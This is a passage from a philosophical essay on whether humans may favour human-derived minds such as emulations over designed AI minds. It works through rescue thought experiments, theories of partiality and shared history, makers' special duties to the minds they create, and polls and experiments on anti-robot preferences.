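Williams thought that "it's a human being" needed no further reason, but Pugh and colleagues disagree. They argue that if humans may put one another first, it must be because belonging to humanity is a valuable relationship, roughly as belonging to a family is. They develop the idea in two papers about human enhancement, the use of drugs, genetic changes or other technology to give people longer lives, sharper minds or better characters. Opponents of enhancement often claim that human nature is too valuable to alter. Pugh and colleagues doubt this, since unguided evolution produced that nature, and they ask whether opponents would do better to say only that human nature is ours.

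A defender of priority for emulations could appeal to the same relationship, provided that Joan belongs to it and Corin doesn't.

### An old table and the Great Pyramid

Both papers start from G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher who defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something better could replace them. He distinguished particular valuing from personal valuing, and Pugh and colleagues give an example of each. Suppose builders could put up a finer pyramid at Giza, but only by demolishing the Great Pyramid. Someone who still sees a reason to keep the Great Pyramid is showing particular valuing. In personal valuing, people value a thing for its connection to them, even if it isn't any good. A family may keep a dining table that barely stands up because a dead relative built it, or because of the conversations they have had around it.

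Cohen valued human beings both as creatures of a valuable sort and because "they are us". He would not even want a genetic treatment to remove envy, since he suspected that our faults are part of what we cherish.

Particular valuing gives no reason to choose between Joan and Corin, because both already exist and are valuable. Personal valuing might, but it has to meet the discriminatory partiality objection, so Pugh and colleagues ask what underlies the claim that "they are us". In the case of the table, they think the answer is often a history, such as the family having eaten there for thirty years.

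### Three rescues

A fire has trapped a permanently unconscious human in one room and a benevolent extraterrestrial in another, and you have time to reach only one of them. The extraterrestrial is a person in Singer's sense, and Pugh and colleagues think you must save her. This isn't partiality towards persons as a group, because you would be responding to what she is, and anyone else at the fire would have the same reason to save her. By the same reasoning, Corin would have priority over an emulation that had permanently lost consciousness.

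Now suppose that the human is awake and, like the extraterrestrial, a person. *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* finds it plausible that you may save the human, and adds that on some views you must. The two victims are equal in the qualities that give them a claim on strangers, so a reason to prefer the human would have to come from the human's relation to you.

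This second rescue is weaker evidence than it looks. When two claims are exactly equal, a rescuer may usually go to the nearer room or toss a coin, and nobody infers that nearness is a valuable relationship. We can test whether common humanity is a reason by making the claims slightly unequal, so that the human stands to lose twenty years of life and the extraterrestrial twenty-one. A coin toss now looks wrong, so if you may still save the human, your tie to the human gives you some reason to do so.

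Pugh and colleagues mostly deny it that much weight. They call reasons of partiality for humanity "very weak", and suggest that reasons based on personhood take lexical priority, meaning that partiality counts only when those reasons are equally strong on both sides. On this view the extraterrestrial's extra year decides whom to rescue, and so would an extra day. McMahan's limit of doing "marginally more" for fellow humans could allow slightly more partiality. If *w* is 1.05, the human's twenty years count as twenty-one and the two claims balance, but the extraterrestrial has the stronger claim if she would lose twenty-two. Under either rule, the preference for humans may decide more cases than it seems to, because a rescuer can't measure anyone's future to the day and will treat many close cases as ties.

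Everyone who has judged the second rescue so far is human, as is one of the two victims, so their judgement may be biased. Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, argues that intuitions in favour of one's own species are a promising target for debunking, because they benefit the people who have them whether or not they are true. Psychologists have found some evidence that people who favour their own species also tend to hold racist and sexist attitudes, though Hopster calls such findings preliminary. The possibility of bias doesn't refute the judgement about the rescue, just as an evolutionary explanation didn't refute Ruth's feeling for her separated brother, but it gives people a reason to look for independent support.

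In the third rescue, you can save either humanity or an alien civilisation that is objectively more valuable. Pugh and colleagues think you may plausibly save humanity, "at least up to a point", just as a person may sometimes put her family ahead of the greater good. They cite Robert Adams, who suggested that we may prefer the continuation of humanity to its replacement by a more excellent species.

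This permission seems to conflict with the idea of a tie-breaker, because if the other civilisation is worth more, there is no tie. The two can be compatible if the extra value comes from the aliens' culture rather than their numbers. Suppose that each planet has eight billion inhabitants of equal status, but the aliens have better music and deeper mathematics and gave up war long ago. The claims of the individuals then cancel out, and partiality has to outweigh only the excellence of the alien culture. If there were sixteen billion aliens, partiality would also have to outweigh eight billion lives, which a tie-breaker cannot do.

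Applying the third rescue to emulations would require a case in which humanity's survival depended on them. A possible case is a dying Earth that can launch only one ship, with room for either a thousand emulations or a thousand designed minds. Because the numbers are equal, even a tie-breaker could decide. But the designed minds might take the libraries with them, go on treating patients and teach their successors to sing the same carols. Whether sending the designed minds would save humanity or replace it depends on what the human relationship consists of.

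### What humans have done together

Pugh and colleagues draw mainly on Hurka, who based partiality on a shared history and the good it produced. They argue that humans have a common biological and cultural history "with (and crucially only with)" one another. Chimpanzees share some of our biological past and dogs have taken part in our culture, but Pugh and colleagues say that only humans shared in the part of history when people developed and exercised the capacities that set us apart from other animals. That history has produced science, art and much welfare. It has also produced great evil, but they think most of us believe the good outweighs it.

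They also give a forward-looking reason for partiality. Each person's life draws some of its meaning from a shared culture, a long exchange of ideas and ideals among people who will mostly never meet. A woman writing the history of her town would lose much of the point of her work if no one would ever read it. This suggests that her life can go worse when strangers cease to exist, even though she has no personal tie to them. They cite the philosopher John Cottingham, who holds that partiality is justified when it has a place in most plausible plans for a flourishing human life. He also considers "planetism", or favouring creatures from one's own planet, though he seems sceptical of it. Planetism would not justify favouring others over Corin, who has never left Earth.

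A white nationalist could try to argue similarly that white Europeans have a past they share only with one another, and that it gave the world cathedrals and calculus. Part of the reply is that he has the history wrong. European mathematicians used numerals that came from India by way of Arabic scholars, so people outside the group contributed to the achievement. Also, much of what white people did together *as* white people, such as running slave plantations, was evil, and Hurka denies that an evil history can justify partiality. Human history has been more clearly exclusive, because nobody else was around to contribute. But if designed minds do research and write songs alongside people, a defender of human partiality will be appealing to a shared past that was exclusive only until a certain date.

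In *Our Fellow Creatures*, McMahan (2005) compares species membership with other relations. Most people think that the relation between parent and child matters morally and that shared membership of the animal kingdom doesn't, while liberals regard common race as a pernicious basis for loyalty. McMahan likens common species to common race because he considers both purely biological. He adds that if the relation did matter, it would give reasons only to those who stand in it. A Martian firefighter would therefore have no such reason to prefer the human.

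Grau (2015), in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation*, quotes another argument in which McMahan compares humanity with a nation. A nation gives people security and a sense of belonging, but being human, McMahan writes, "does not significantly differentiate us from anything else", so people take no pride in it. Grau objects that someone arguing against nationalism is quite likely to say "But we are all human beings!", and that this appeal has force.

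Grau and McMahan were both writing about a world without designed minds like Corin. In *The ethics of killing*, McMahan suggests that favouring our own species tends to make us less sensitive to the lives of other sentient beings, and he sees something similar in nationalism. Once designed minds worked in hospitals and offices, being human would set people apart from some of their colleagues, and they might well start to take pride in it. Humanity would then resemble a nation more closely than McMahan allowed, with the same dangers. The plea that Grau quotes has usually served to include people, but if a manager made it at a staff meeting with Corin in the room, it would serve to exclude Corin.

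Pugh and colleagues describe their account as a brief sketch in need of further defence. They report that Cottingham and Scheffler, whose theories of partiality they draw on, are both sceptical that those theories can make sense of partiality for humanity. They concede that if their account fails, this partiality may be an irrational bias on a par with sexism and racism.

### Deciding whom to create

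Pugh and colleagues suggest that partiality may be easier to justify when we are choosing which beings to bring into existence. Saving one victim from a burning building means abandoning the other, but nobody harms a being by never creating it. A reason too weak to outweigh any real claim might therefore be strong enough to decide what sort of beings there should be. On this view, people could decline to replace themselves with superior successors, even if replacement would be better from an impartial point of view.

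The hospital might face a small version of this choice. It needs a third pharmacist and could commission another emulation or another designed mind. Neither candidate exists yet, so neither has a claim that partiality would have to override. The board might choose the emulation because its members want human lives to continue in some form, which seems a respectable reason. But other people's interests still count. Patients will want whichever pharmacist makes fewer mistakes, and Corin might like a colleague of his own kind.

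The board's reason also no longer applies once the new mind is running. If the board commissions a designed mind after all, it can't later justify neglecting that mind by saying it would have preferred to make an emulation, just as parents who hoped for a girl owe their son no less.

### Neighbours made of silicon

Pugh and colleagues say that humans share their history only with other members of *Homo sapiens*, which again seems to exclude Joan. But they hold that species membership matters because of this history, not in itself. One of Savulescu's thought experiments helps to show which part of the history might matter.

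In the version Grau reports, we discover that half of the human population is silicon-based, not carbon-based. Savulescu expects we wouldn't be much bothered, and concludes that species membership can't be what we care about. Grau again replies that both halves would still fall under the everyday concept of a human being. The philosopher Timothy Chappell, discussing a similar example from Peter Carruthers, prefers to say that we would accept more than one species as persons. Grau doesn't think much depends on which description we choose.

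If partiality rests on shared history, it matters whether that history must be biological as well as cultural. Pugh and colleagues speak of the two together, which is natural because every known case has both. Savulescu calls his scenario "covert alien coexistence", which suggests that the silicon neighbours come from a different evolutionary line. Yet they sat beside us at school, served in the same wars and wrote some of the songs we know by heart. If we would still think of them as our own people, then shared cultural history is enough to support the tie. That would allow partiality towards Joan, who no longer has any human biology, but it would also prevent a defender of partiality from excluding Corin on biological grounds.

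He can still point out that the neighbours passed for human all their lives. They had bodies and childhoods and expected to grow old, whereas Corin never sat beside anyone at school. But this leaves open how much of the human past a mind must have shared to justify partiality, and many possible minds would have shared less of it than Joan and more than Corin.

### From a scanned adult to a trained system

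Joan meets nearly every condition the account sets out. Her program came from a brain that evolution shaped and that people taught to speak, read and dispense medicines. She has also spent a lifetime taking part in the common enterprise, or at least remembers doing so. Either way, if shared history permits someone to save a human from the fire before an extraterrestrial stranger, it presumably permits them to save Joan first too.

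Suppose that doctors scan the brain of a dying newborn, and that the emulation, Pia, grows up on a server. She has never had a grazed knee or a warm bath, except in simulation. If her parents talk to her every day and she joins a class of other children, her lack of a bodily childhood seems a small gap in what she shares with us. Suppose instead that a laboratory raises her alone in an invented world, with a language nobody else speaks. She still descends from a human brain, but she has almost no part in human culture. She has an enormous claim on our help because of what the laboratory did to her. That claim comes from her need and her moral status, so it would be just as strong if she were a designed mind.

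On heavy editing, Pugh and colleagues think that partiality for humanity counts against changes that rupture our common history or our connection with other people, but much less against gradual changes. They draw an analogy with the psychological theory of personal identity, on which an old woman can be the same person as a child she no longer remembers, because overlapping links of memory, belief and desire connect the years in between. A species could similarly change beyond recognition while each generation remained close to the last. They add that humans have already lengthened their lives a good deal without breaking the connection, and that partiality might even favour living longer, since ageing takes away much that people value.

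Suppose engineers spend one afternoon removing Joan's fear of death, her sense of humour and her native language, and give her a way of thinking that no human could follow. On this account, she would probably lose all or nearly all of her tie to us. If she made the same changes herself over three hundred years, talking to people throughout, the tie might survive. The two resulting minds could be identical, but a theory based on history can treat them differently, just as it can treat a wife and her perfect replica differently. A more serious problem is that gradual change can continue indefinitely. After another thousand years, Joan might have less in common with any living human than Corin has now, and the account would still connect her to us through a long chain of small steps.

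Some people wouldn't mind where the chain led. In *Partiality*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, the economist Robin Hanson tells the philosopher Agnes Callard that human culture has changed enormously over history and that he feels little attachment to its present form. He likes love and laughter, but suspects that many kinds of mind would have them. Callard replies that he and his opponents then have only brute preferences, and that neither side has given the other a reason. Pugh and colleagues try to give one by appealing to continuity, but they admit that it isn't clear how to tell when a technology would break that continuity.

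The fourth mind has no donor. Engineers build it from general brain anatomy, copying the usual layout of regions and the usual types of neuron, and it turns out to be jealous, curious and afraid of the dark. It counts as a designed mind because nobody copied a particular brain, but evolution produced the layout that the engineers copied, much as it produced the layout of Pia's brain. Emma, the composite emulation described by Bradley and Saad, falls somewhere between a designed mind and a copy of a particular brain.

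These cases make it harder to say which minds count as "human-derived". The clear cases are minds like Joan, whose structure comes from one brain. Emma's structure comes from thousands, none of which accounts for much of her. A mind built from an atlas of brain anatomy also has human donors, though more distant ones, because the atlas summarises particular brains that people dissected or scanned. A lawmaker could draw the line where engineers stop preserving a recognisable individual. That would suit laws on inheritance or next of kin, because it settles whose mother or brother a mind might be. But the history of the species belongs equally to every donor, so a mind in the fire would be no nearer to the human past if an engineer had built it from one scan rather than an average of ten.

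The fifth mind is Corin, if we suppose engineers trained him on human writing. He inherited human culture through several thousand years of letters, recipes, proofs, jokes and complaints, but he has no donor, and nobody copied his layout from a brain.

### Inheriting a culture and taking part in it

One reply to Corin is that he has only read about our history. Imagine two extraterrestrials. The first has spent forty years in orbit listening to our broadcasts and reading our books, but has never spoken to anyone on Earth. The second has never opened a human book, but has worked as a nurse on a human ward for ten years. If both were in the fire, the nurse would have a much stronger claim to a shared history with us. The first knows more about us, but has never exchanged ideas with us, because it has only received ours.

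On his first morning, Corin has contributed as little as the reader has. But the reader already had a mind and a home before she took an interest in us, whereas human writing formed Corin's mind and he has no other culture to go back to. This makes his position a little more like a child's. Anthropic, the company that develops the AI system Claude, sees some analogy between shaping Claude and raising a child, but it stresses that it has much more influence than a parent and also has a commercial motive. It also calls Claude "a new sort of entity", and a mind can owe nearly all its ideas to human beings and still be in a situation that no human has been in. Anthropic regards Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain, so although engineers made Claude much as they made Corin, others may not owe Claude what they owe Corin.

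The defender can't insist on contribution, though, because a newborn baby hasn't invented anything or exchanged ideas with anyone either. If she already shares in human history, there are three likely explanations. She may share in it because she descends from people who made it, but then the argument rests on descent again, which gave little support for partiality towards Ruth's separated brother. Or perhaps she counts because she will take part later, but so will a designed mind that starts work soon. Or she may count because a family has already taken her in, but some families might also take in a designed mind, and some babies have nobody to take them in.

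Adults are in a similar position when it comes to the most impressive parts of the history, such as language and agriculture, which nobody alive today helped to develop. We received them mostly by copying our elders and later by reading. If receiving them gives us a share in the achievement, a mind that received them through training has some share as well. But if only those who did the work have a share, two living strangers have much less history in common than Pugh and colleagues suppose.

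Descent could still make a difference of degree. Joan inherited human history through her brain's development as well as through other people's words, which were Corin's only source. But Pugh and colleagues found only very weak reasons to prefer a human to a being from another planet with whom the rescuer shared no history. The reasons to prefer Joan to Corin must be weaker still, since the rescuer shares a great deal with both. After ten years in the pharmacy, Corin has also done what the extraterrestrial nurse did.

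If the technician had to choose between Corin and the version of Pia whom the laboratory raised alone, shared history would be a reason to choose Corin, even though only Pia descends from a human brain.

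## Makers and the minds they design: special duties owed to designed minds

Corin's strongest claims so far have come from his ten years in the pharmacy. On his first morning, he has not yet checked a prescription or made a friend. The laboratory that designed him has been running him for an hour when the cooling in its machine room fails, and it has one spare machine. A company across town that runs the emulation of Leon, the retired bus driver, asks to borrow the spare because its own machines are failing too. Nobody at the laboratory has met Leon or known Corin for more than an hour. May the laboratory keep the machine for Corin?

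Schwitzgebel and Garza think that makers owe a creation like Corin more than they owe a human stranger. Their epigraph comes from *Frankenstein*, where the creature says that Frankenstein, his maker, owes him justice, and even affection, before anyone else.

### The ten-dollar robot

Schwitzgebel and Garza start by rejecting the excuse that a maker may end a designed mind's life because it owes its existence to the maker. Suppose you build a robot with a fully human-like mind for $1,000, and it costs $10 a month to run. After a couple of years, you would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. The robot protests that its life is worth as much as yours. You answer that it owes its life to you and should be grateful for the time it has had. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare this with Ana and Vijay, who raise a happy son until his ninth birthday, then kill him painlessly because they would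 rather buy a boat than keep paying to raise him. They would never have had him if they had known they would have to pay until he was eighteen. Obviously, neither this nor anything he owes them for his existence excuses killing him.

Ana and Vijay owe the boy support that strangers don't. They must buy his shoes or find somebody who will, while a neighbour who declines to buy them does nothing wrong. The killing doesn't show this special duty, because a stranger may not kill the boy either. Schwitzgebel and Garza hold that, like a parent, anyone who deliberately creates a mind like Corin takes on the burden of supporting him, or at least of sending him into the world with a fair chance of a satisfactory life.

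They compare this burden with three familiar relationships. An employer's duties are probably too weak, except where a mind that can already support itself freely joins a new household or firm. A parent's duties come closer when the mind couldn't survive without its maker, though Corin, unlike a baby, could reason like an adult in his first hour. The duties of a god fit best when the maker has nearly total control, as when somebody runs a simulated world of conscious characters and can send them disasters or restore an earlier saved version. *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be* (2024), which discusses artificial life more broadly, adds the duties of an owner to a pet, a comparison that seems better suited to creatures simpler than Corin.

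A sceptic might reply that obligations weaken with distance, so that we owe most to our families, less to neighbours and fellow citizens, and least to beings outside our species. Schwitzgebel connects this view with the Confucian ideal of graded love. But he points out that species may be only one of several kinds of distance, and that a creator and its creation might be very close in some morally relevant sense. If so, the laboratory would owe more to Corin than to Leon, a stranger from another city. Schwitzgebel's remark doesn't specify what makes them close, but acquaintance can't explain it after only an hour.

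### Causing, controlling and taking on a role

The simplest explanation is that the laboratory caused Corin to exist. If Ruth knocks a man off the pier, she has a stronger duty to pull him out than bystanders do. *What Is the Libertarian Theory of Parental Obligations* (2025) similarly argues that parents have enforceable duties because they created the child's peril. The laboratory likewise created a mind that will stop if its machine stops.

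Causal theories have trouble picking out who is responsible, as the example of the landlord who rented a couple their bedroom showed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* calls this the "too many parents" problem, and gives the example of the friend who introduced the couple. Corin would have many more parents, including the chip factory, the investors and everyone whose letters and recipes went into his training. A stricter definition of "cause" could exclude them, but philosophers may just be adjusting the definition to get the answer they want. *A lost cause?* argues that any theory basing parental obligations on causal responsibility for a child's existence faces fundamental problems.

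Causing a mind to exist may also create weaker duties than Schwitzgebel and Garza want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brake argues that people who cause a needy child to exist may owe it "procreative costs", which fall short of the full responsibilities of parenthood. On a narrow view, they must repair the child's neediness by seeing it through to adulthood, while a richer view also requires them to love it and make it content with its condition. Even on the narrow view, the laboratory would owe Corin the spare machine, since he needs to keep running and can't yet earn his living. After ten years of wages he could rent a machine himself, so on that view the laboratory would owe him less, even though his colleagues had come to owe him more.

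Schwitzgebel and Garza also stress how much control makers have. Parents have little say over a baby's temperament, but engineers might set a designed mind's default level of happiness, and could make it more or less likely to find friends and meaningful work. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) discusses their comparison with parents and adds that makers never had the mind's consent. If the laboratory gave Corin a dread of being switched off, the laboratory is responsible for his fear this morning as well as for the failing machine.

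Basing makers' duties on control helps with the problem of too many parents. The friend who introduced the couple didn't decide what their daughter would be like, and a woman whose letters ended up in Corin's training didn't design Corin. Control also distinguishes Corin's case from Leon's. The company that runs Leon controls his surroundings, so it owes him a working machine, but it copied his character from a man who already had it. Unless it has edited him heavily, it is responsible for less than Corin's designers are. If control is what matters, makers will often owe more to designed minds than to emulations.

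The control that matters can't be only the control that makers actually use, or they could owe less by being careless. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes the character that Anthropic wants its AI system to have, and acknowledges that imprecise training will probably leave some traits that don't fit. Suppose a laboratory never checked whether its methods would make Corin miserable, and they did. It shouldn't owe him less because his misery was an accident. The relevant control must therefore include what the makers could have checked and their power not to make him at all.

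Voluntarists instead base these duties on a person's acceptance of a role. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a couple, the Khans, choose an egg provider, a sperm provider and a woman to carry the baby, intending all along to raise it themselves. People who base parenthood on intention regard the Khans as the baby's only parents. In another example, a sperm bank mixes up its samples, and Bessie has a child from sperm that Bruce had stored before risky medical treatment. Many people hesitate to say that Bruce has a father's responsibilities.

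Like the Khans, the laboratory arranged everything on purpose. But the Khans meant to bring up a child, while the laboratory may have meant only to sell a pharmacist, so it could say that it never agreed to be a parent. Bradley and Saad tell a similar story, in which OpenMind builds its emulations to solve humanity's most pressing problems.

Most people wouldn't excuse a man from responsibility for his child because he had wanted sex but not a baby. Millum, writing about accidental fathers, finds it implausible that stretches of DNA could explain a father's responsibility, and thinks it more likely to arise from what he did. He admits that this can look unfair to some fathers. A laboratory that designs a mind has a weaker excuse than any of these fathers, because it worked for years to produce the mind and knew that the mind would need somewhere to run.

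Companies can also take on duties explicitly. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights (the learned numbers that make up each model) of the Claude models it has released for as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases such as a legal order to delete them. It says it will interview models before retiring them and record their preferences about future models. It also says it can't yet answer what it and Claude owe each other. A company that makes a public commitment has a reason to keep it whichever theory of parenthood is right, even if nobody knows whether the model has moral status.

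The grounds work best in combination. Accepting a role explains why a hospital acquires duties to a designed mind that it adopts but didn't create. Control explains why the designer owes more than the chip factory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a pluralist theory, on which causing a child and intending to raise it could each be enough for parenthood, but says that philosophers haven't yet developed it in depth.

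On Corin's first morning, causation and control both give the laboratory reason to keep the machine for him. It probably has a duty to do so if he and Leon stand to lose the same amount. But if Corin would lose twenty years and Leon thirty, the laboratory can justify choosing Corin only when *w* is greater than 1.5. Most people would allow parents at least that much partiality, even on the day their baby is born, when they too have known it for only an hour. Makers who planned a product and not a child may be entitled to less, and nobody has worked out how much less. However large *w* is, they may not take Leon's last working machine to save Corin.

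### Who the maker is

Suppose Hester, an engineer, set the default mood of Corin, a designed mind, and three hundred other people worked on the rest of him. If she resigns, it would be strange to make her pay for his electricity. She may still owe him something, such as a warning if she learns that the mood she chose is making him ill. But the laboratory should bear most of the cost of looking after him, because it has the money, the machines and the power to alter him.

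However, Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that states and profit-seeking firms may lack normal parental instincts. They want regulation to prevent the creation of minds that wouldn't have good enough lives. They also don't think a mind's approval of its own creation is enough to justify creating it, since engineers could design a miserable mind to approve.

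Bostrom and Shulman treat both the original developer and whoever causes a particular instance to exist as creators. If the hospital starts a second Corin for the Christmas rush, it becomes a maker too, and it can't justify switching him off in January by saying that the laboratory wrote the program. A maker doesn't have to be human, either. In *New in Draft*, two adult AI persons, Shriya and Alaleh, blend their initial settings to create an infant in a blank robot body, and then bring it up. Their child would have parents in nearly every sense that matters, and no human would owe it anything as its maker.

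A defender of priority for emulations can accept all of this and reply that the laboratory's duty binds only the laboratory. Bostrom and Yudkowsky said only that creators could have special duties, and the technician on the night shift didn't create anyone. Corin's tie to his makers gives the technician no more reason to move him than Joan's tie to Nell gives the technician to move Joan. The reply is correct, so the duties of a few firms don't justify a national preference for designed minds.

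But the public may have had a part in making Corin. Suppose parliament licensed the laboratory, taxpayers bought its computers, and hospitals across the country now rely on minds like his. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that people share responsibility for harm to their society's AIs if they knowingly or negligently accept the policies that cause it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that society may owe compensation to the early AI systems that lead to very powerful ones, either for the great benefits they bring or for the restrictions they bear for public safety. Citizens who never worked on Corin's design could have duties of these kinds.

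These collective duties are weaker than a maker's own, and they don't clearly put Corin ahead of Joan. A state that licenses a fertility clinic doesn't become a parent of every child conceived there, though it must step in if the parents die or disappear. In the same way, it should find Corin a machine to run on if his laboratory goes bankrupt. But parliament presumably licensed the brain scanner as well, and patients benefit from Joan's work too, so the state would owe her the same protection. Compensation for restrictions could be an exception. If the state confined Corin for two years of safety tests and let Joan start work at once, it would owe him compensation that it doesn't owe her.

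### Mind children and descendants

Some writers would treat humanity as a whole as the parent. The roboticist Hans Moravec called his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In *After Life*, an essay from the following year, he anticipates a time when the minds we build match "those that grow in our skulls" and our descendants design still cleverer offspring. In a 1995 interview recorded by Elon University, he says that robots will no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. The comparison is not entirely reassuring, because parents die. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, in The New Atlantis, quotes a passage from *Mind Children* that describes a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

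In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Robin Hanson argues that AIs are literally our descendants. He defines your "genes" as whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and that of your descendants, and says that for at least the last ten thousand years most human genes in this sense have been in culture. He argues that we are now giving AIs our laughter, friendship, law and music, and that they will tend to pass these on to the AIs they help to build. Hanson concludes that fighting AIs because they are strange would be a "huge evolutionary mistake", since natural selection favours creatures that indulge their descendants, including very different ones.

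*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) objects that Hanson confuses two kinds of inheritance. Machines may inherit our ideas, but they don't inherit our DNA, and a creature whose DNA is about to die out is not mistaken to resist. The paper adds that Hanson's definition would count even the bacteria that leave our gut as our descendants.

Hanson replies in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that "descendant" is a technical term in the general theory of selection for any later thing that resembles an earlier one because the earlier one caused it to. He accepts that a pebble is your descendant if you kick it into other pebbles and knock them the same way, and that a novel is its author's descendant. This makes his usage consistent, but it weakens any moral argument based on it, because nobody has parental duties to a pebble. One of his readers similarly objects that broadening the word doesn't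 show why people's concern for human descendants should extend to everything the broader word covers.

Hanson also calls partiality "infertile" when selection doesn't favour it. His example in *To Imagine AI, Imagine No AI* is people on Earth who forbid space settlement because they fear the settlers will change and come to dominate. That policy may be foolish, but whether selection favours a loyalty is a poor test of whether it is justified. Ruth can have good reason to save her adopted brother even though doing so does nothing for her genes.

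A defender of emulations gains little by insisting on the ordinary meaning of "descendant", because Joan has no DNA to pass on. If a copied mind is enough for descent, she qualifies, but the defender must then explain why inherited culture is not enough for Corin. *2012 Robin Hanson comment on Intelligence Explosion* quotes Hanson listing both cell-by-cell emulations of human brains and brain-inspired AIs as descendants. The phrase "mind children" is now also used for uploading. The Guardian's *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (2026) opens with a Silicon Valley dinner where the host marvelled that his guests belonged to the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because people could upload their consciousness instead.

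Ruth had little reason to give her separated brother priority, even though his descent was undisputed, because they had not shared a life. A laboratory that designs a mind, switches it on and makes it depend on a particular machine has a better reason to look after that mind than humans have to look after everything that resembles them.

The defence of priority for emulations therefore supports priority for designed minds equally well. Corin and Leon have equal moral status, some ties justify priority between equals, and the laboratory has such a tie to Corin but not to Leon, so it may put Corin first. Nell can make the same argument for her mother, Joan. Suppose Nell and the laboratory both telephone the hospital to ask for its last spare machine, Nell for Joan and the laboratory for Corin. Each has a special obligation to ask. But the technician who answers is neither Joan's daughter nor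 Corin's maker, so she can't decide whom to save on the grounds that people may favour their own.

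## Newcomers from another universe: what polls and experiments show about preferring humans

The technician may still feel that she should move Joan, and a defender could take that feeling as a sign of a tie that the arguments don't account for. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and ethics of AI, ran three informal Twitter polls that bear on what such feelings are about. He asked his followers whether they would accept immigrants from another universe who came through a portal.

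In one poll, the newcomers were "a society of humans who are very similar to us". In another, they were people who "look & act like humans", except that "each of them only cares about their family". In the last, they also looked and acted like humans, but "they only care about maximizing paperclips", a stock example in writing about AI of a goal that nobody else would value. Barnett stressed that all three groups were biological and had human-level intelligence.

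While voting was still open, he reported that his followers were much happier to admit the humans like us than either of the other groups. He gave no percentages or vote count. Most of his followers were effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, so even the final figures would have reflected the views of a small and unusual group.

Barnett concluded that nobody could really defend this pattern of votes without appealing, at least implicitly, to partiality towards humanity. He was criticising longtermists, who give great weight to the far future. Many of them treat keeping humans in charge as the main aim of AI policy. Barnett thinks AIs are likely to have moral status and that a civilisation of AIs could be as valuable as a human one. He says human extinction would be a devastating tragedy for the eight billion people who died, but that it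 would not destroy all the future's value, because the AIs would carry on. He suspects that longtermists resist this conclusion out of partiality, and that if pressed they would talk about the altruism of the human species instead.

### Descent, values, likeness and safety

A critic who replied to Barnett suggested a better comparison between two groups. The first is humans who have inherited an unshakeable desire for paperclips and will pass it on to all their descendants. The second is aliens who differ from us in nearly every way, but who have something like our ideas of pain, happiness and altruism and take morality about as seriously as we do. The critic was almost as happy with these aliens as with humans like us, and quite unhappy with the paperclip humans. If the aliens were considerably more altruistic than we are, the critic would prefer them to us.

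Barnett answered that he counted an unfounded belief in human goodness as a kind of partiality. He argued that people would call it partial if he proposed that AI should follow his friends' values because they were unusually thoughtful. They probably would, but the word then covers both overrating people and being loyal to them. Someone who overrates his friends' wisdom should change his mind when he sees the evidence, while a loyal friend can admit they are no wiser than anyone else. The partiality defence depends on loyalty. As the critic pointed out, someone can think human control better than literal paperclip maximising without being loyal to humans or overrating them.

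The polls varied too many things at once for us to tell these motives apart. Voters may have chosen the humans like us for their descent, their values, their resemblance to us or the safety of having them as neighbours. It isn't clear whether people who "look & act like humans" are human. People could favour emulations over designed minds for the same four reasons, and only descent is a tie of the kind the defence needs. Suppose engineers altered the emulation of Leon, the bus driver, until he cared only about paperclips and thought in ways nobody could follow. He would still come from a human brain, but people who had favoured him for his values, his likeness to them or his harmlessness would no longer have a reason to do so.

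The same people would probably warm to a humane designed mind. Barnett expects developers to select AIs for helpfulness and kindness, which evolution did not mainly select for in us. If he is right, someone who votes on values might well prefer Corin to an emulation that has kept its donor's selfishness. Existing research also suggests that people respond to qualities a designed mind could have. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reviews studies in which participants showed more concern for AIs when researchers emphasised the AIs' human-likeness, helpfulness to others, autonomy or capacity for experience.

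### One photograph, two labels

Controlled experiments can hold more of these factors constant. In one of the six studies in *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025), participants saw a photograph of a woman who supposedly worked in a pharmacy. The researchers told some of them that she was a human employee and others that she was an advanced humanoid robot. A third group saw a real robot. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants expected their comfort shopping there to be 9.11 with the human and 5.35 with the supposed robot, a gap of about one and a half standard deviations (*d* = 1.52), which is very large for psychology. Their ratings of how far she had consciousness and a soul differed even more, at 8.60 for the human and 1.68 for the supposed robot (*d* = 2.95).

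Looks can't explain the result, because the researchers used one photograph, but doubts about the robot's mind could. They had said only that the robot could help customers, answer questions and work as a cashier. In another study, with 201 people, they described the robots as "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way". Participants still gave the human assistant better ratings (6.83 against 5.27, *d* = 0.69) and still doubted that the robot had consciousness, a soul, empathy or any experience of meaning. When the researchers controlled for how biological and how conscious the assistant seemed, the label no longer made a significant difference.

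De Freitas and colleagues call this speciesism. But the results would fit about as well if participants thought a machine could pass for human and feel nothing. Someone who thinks so rejects the first step of the partiality argument, which assumes that humans and such machines are equals, so she isn't favouring humans over equals. A further study of 200 people supports this explanation. Those who watched a professor argue that robots could have conscious minds were more comfortable with a robot in a shop than those who heard the opposite case (5.11 against 3.88), and keener to have one as a companion.

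Beliefs about minds may not fully explain the preference for humans. In a larger study, with a final sample of 610 people, one group rated a shop assistant they thought was human, then rated her again after learning she was a robot. Their second ratings averaged 5.53, close to the 5.67 from people who had known from the start, while a human assistant averaged 6.44. Two days earlier, the researchers had also measured participants' speciesism, using statements such as one saying that robots will always count for less than humans. Among the 35% who scored lowest, knowing from the start that the assistant was a robot made no significant difference to their ratings.

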